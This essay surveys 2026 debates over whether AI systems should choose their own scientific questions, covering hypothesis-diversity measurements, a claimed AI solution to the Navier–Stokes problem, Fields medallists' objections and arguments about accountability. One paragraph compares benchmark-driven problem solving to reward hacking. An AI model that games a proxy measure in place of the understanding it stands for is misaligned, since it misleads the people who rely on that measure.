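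*Limited novelty.* The programs may combine familiar ideas well but fail to suggest a new way of thinking about a problem. If a few systems dominate, they could also undo recent progress in making research communities more diverse. Khosrowi is sceptical of the evidence of novelty so far, because it comes mainly from experts' ratings and carefully selected demonstrations. Better models might remove this concern more easily than the other three.

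Whether a disease deserves more attention than a climate risk depends partly on moral and political values. Khosrowi sees several problems with having people set those values and letting the program find the best way to serve them. Scientists often discover what matters only as they work, as AI researchers did with algorithmic bias. The program's recommendations may also reflect values that nobody chose, and scientists competing for papers and grants have little incentive to check.

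Funding panels have many of the same faults. Their priorities influence what researchers propose, and their members don't always state their values. Khosrowi answers that automation spreads any fault much further. That is plausible if many scientists use the same few systems, but he doesn't measure it. He also accepts that current evidence gives no compelling reason to use these programs more or less, and he recommends simulations and experiments to find out how they change research.

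### The case for letting systems choose

Khosrowi quotes several people who want to automate more of science. Kitano's Nobel Turing Challenge aims for a highly autonomous system whose discoveries might deserve a Nobel Prize. Gu and Krenn describe a future in which software generates an interesting idea and carries it out. Sourati and Evans built a program that maps which researchers have worked on which materials and properties, and can then look for promising combinations that nobody is well placed to think of. They report that the resulting "alien" hypotheses outperformed published discoveries.

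Even critics accept part of this argument. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls autonomous AI scientists a goal worth pursuing, because expert judgement is scarce and scientists have incentives to avoid long, risky projects. Senior scientists' reluctance to pursue AI-generated hypotheses may also reflect this caution. The paper also cites a 2016 study of how to make new crystals, in which a program trained partly on chemists' unpublished failures chose better trials than experienced chemists did.

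An AI system that tests its own ideas doesn't have to persuade a committee. AutoDiscovery tested hypotheses on patient records for about 19 cents each, so a bad choice wasted almost no money. The case for letting AI choose its own questions is weaker when tests are expensive, because each project takes money from another and a bad choice matters more.

Bisht and colleagues argue that current systems can't yet do autonomous science outside fields such as mathematics, and that larger models and better software around them won't be enough. In the successes that builders cite, including Robin, people specified the problem and the criteria for success. The paper's main example is the search for a solid electrolyte, the material that carries ions through a battery. A program can propose materials that conduct ions well, but a person has to decide whether conductivity matters more than stability,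 ease of manufacture or recycling. Bisht and colleagues fear that AI draws scientists towards whatever is easy to measure. Models also learn from papers, which omit most failures and much practical laboratory knowledge, and later training pulls their answers towards what human raters find familiar.

Bisht and colleagues measured how alike models' ideas are by giving 12 models from four companies 102 papers and asking each model for ten new hypotheses per paper. They counted the effective number of distinct hypotheses, which is 1 if all ten are identical and 10 if they have nothing in common. For papers on AI in materials science, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to 2.9 distinct ones, and ten from ten different models amounted to 3.6. For biology papers, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. So consulting models from more companies added little variety. But these figures compare models only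 with one another, and ten people who had read the same paper might have similar ideas too. Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models' hypotheses were about as varied as human authors'.

In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a crystal pattern that the accepted theory ruled out. Bisht and colleagues think a model trained on the literature of the time would probably have dismissed it. But their example also counts against experts, because Shechtman's colleagues were hostile to the finding for years. He received the Nobel Prize for it 29 years after the observation.

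Bisht and colleagues propose remedies for AI systems' lack of ability, including training on failed experiments and a public register where the systems would record each hypothesis before testing it. If these remedies worked, the group would have much less reason to object to a system that chose its own problems. But Heidari and Mohseni would still want a person to be accountable for the choice.

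### Mathematics as a test case

Bisht and colleagues don't dispute claims of AI autonomy in mathematics, because a program can often check a proof within seconds. The argument in that field is therefore less about whether AI can do the work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. 홍 (2026) reports in the Korean news article *AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협* that the work took 88 hours, thousands of agents and about 130 billion tokens.

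People had posed the problem. The economist Gans notes in *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026) that mathematicians had put it on a list of seven that deserved more attention, each with a prize of $1 million. The origin of the approach is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of imitating a method that he and a colleague had spent months developing, and OpenAI denied having had access to his research.

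Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration on 11 September, days after the announcement. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the ideas until, ideally, students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists object that AI companies use problems as a benchmark and often rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new ideas or credited earlier work.

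Their complaint resembles reward hacking. Counting solved problems was a reasonable way to measure understanding as long as people had to understand a problem to solve it. The declaration is mainly about solving problems, but it is also relevant to choosing them. A company that wants a benchmark will pick a famous problem, while a supervisor may pick an obscure one because a student will learn from it.

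Some mathematicians disagree with the order of priorities. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, writes that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems. He leans toward the second group but doesn't want to call either attitude wrong. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians already build on theorems they don't fully understand. He argues that if mathematical truth also has value apart from anyone's ability to understand it, mathematicians should welcome machines that find more of it.

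Other critics accept the aim but criticize the profession. M. Levent Doğan, whose reply appears alongside Nguyen's, observes that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for how many papers they produce. He finds it strange to blame machines for becoming good at what the profession rewards. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, denies that mathematicians have nurtured students and ideas as carefully as the declaration claims. Both criticisms are about how mathematicians have behaved, so neither shows that understanding is the wrong aim.

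In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) assumes that AI will soon surpass people at most or all of mathematics. He thinks human understanding could still deepen but may well stall if universities don't change.

Success at solving problems doesn't show that AI can pose them. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a theorem that was easy to prove and, once he had the right definitions, easy to state. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding the concepts to express it. Terence Tao argues in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) that a result succeeds if other people value it and want to use it. By that standard, an AI's question could succeed just as a person's could, if mathematicians took it up.

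### Who asks and who answers

The value of a question sometimes depends on who asks it. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove part of Fermat's Last Theorem, not knowing that Leonhard Euler had done so more than 200 years earlier. His attempt added nothing to mathematics, but it led him to discover a pattern in sequences of numbers, and he later understood the topic much better for having found it himself. If a machine had given him the proof, he would have missed that. By contrast, patients benefit equally from a cure for a disease, no matter who thought of looking for it.

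Tan (2025), in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, argues that science gets its value from human priorities, since a bacterium has no wish to understand evolution. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that a human has to ask the question, because a model could pick one that serves human priorities very well. Khosrowi describes a stronger view, which he neither accepts nor rejects, that a discovery is significant only if people played the right part in deciding that it was. Evidence about models' abilities couldn't change the mind of someone who holds that view, but anyone who rejects it needs another reason to leave the choice of questions with people.

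The most practical of these reasons is accountability. If the ivy experiment fails, the bee researcher has to explain to her funder why she spent a winter and forty hives on it. Tan argues that an AI can't be accountable for such a choice, however good it becomes at choosing. He made this argument while introducing his own website for rating research ideas, which depends on people making the selection. Heidari and Mohseni add that current AI systems have no reputation to lose, though their developers can answer for them. Park Han-woo, a South Korean social scientist quoted in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026), opposes excluding AI from research. He would let it make proposals as long as people check and revise the results and take final responsibility for them.

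Defenders of autonomy could accept most of this by holding the laboratory that runs an AI system responsible for what the system studies, much as employers are responsible for their staff. That could work for harm with a clear cause, such as an experiment that injures a patient. It would work less well for waste, because a laboratory that runs thousands of projects chosen by agents may employ nobody who can explain why any one of them deserved funding.

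Neglected questions are an even harder problem. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that private owners may direct the most capable systems towards profitable products and away from neglected diseases. Like funding committees, companies rarely have to explain why they passed over a disease.
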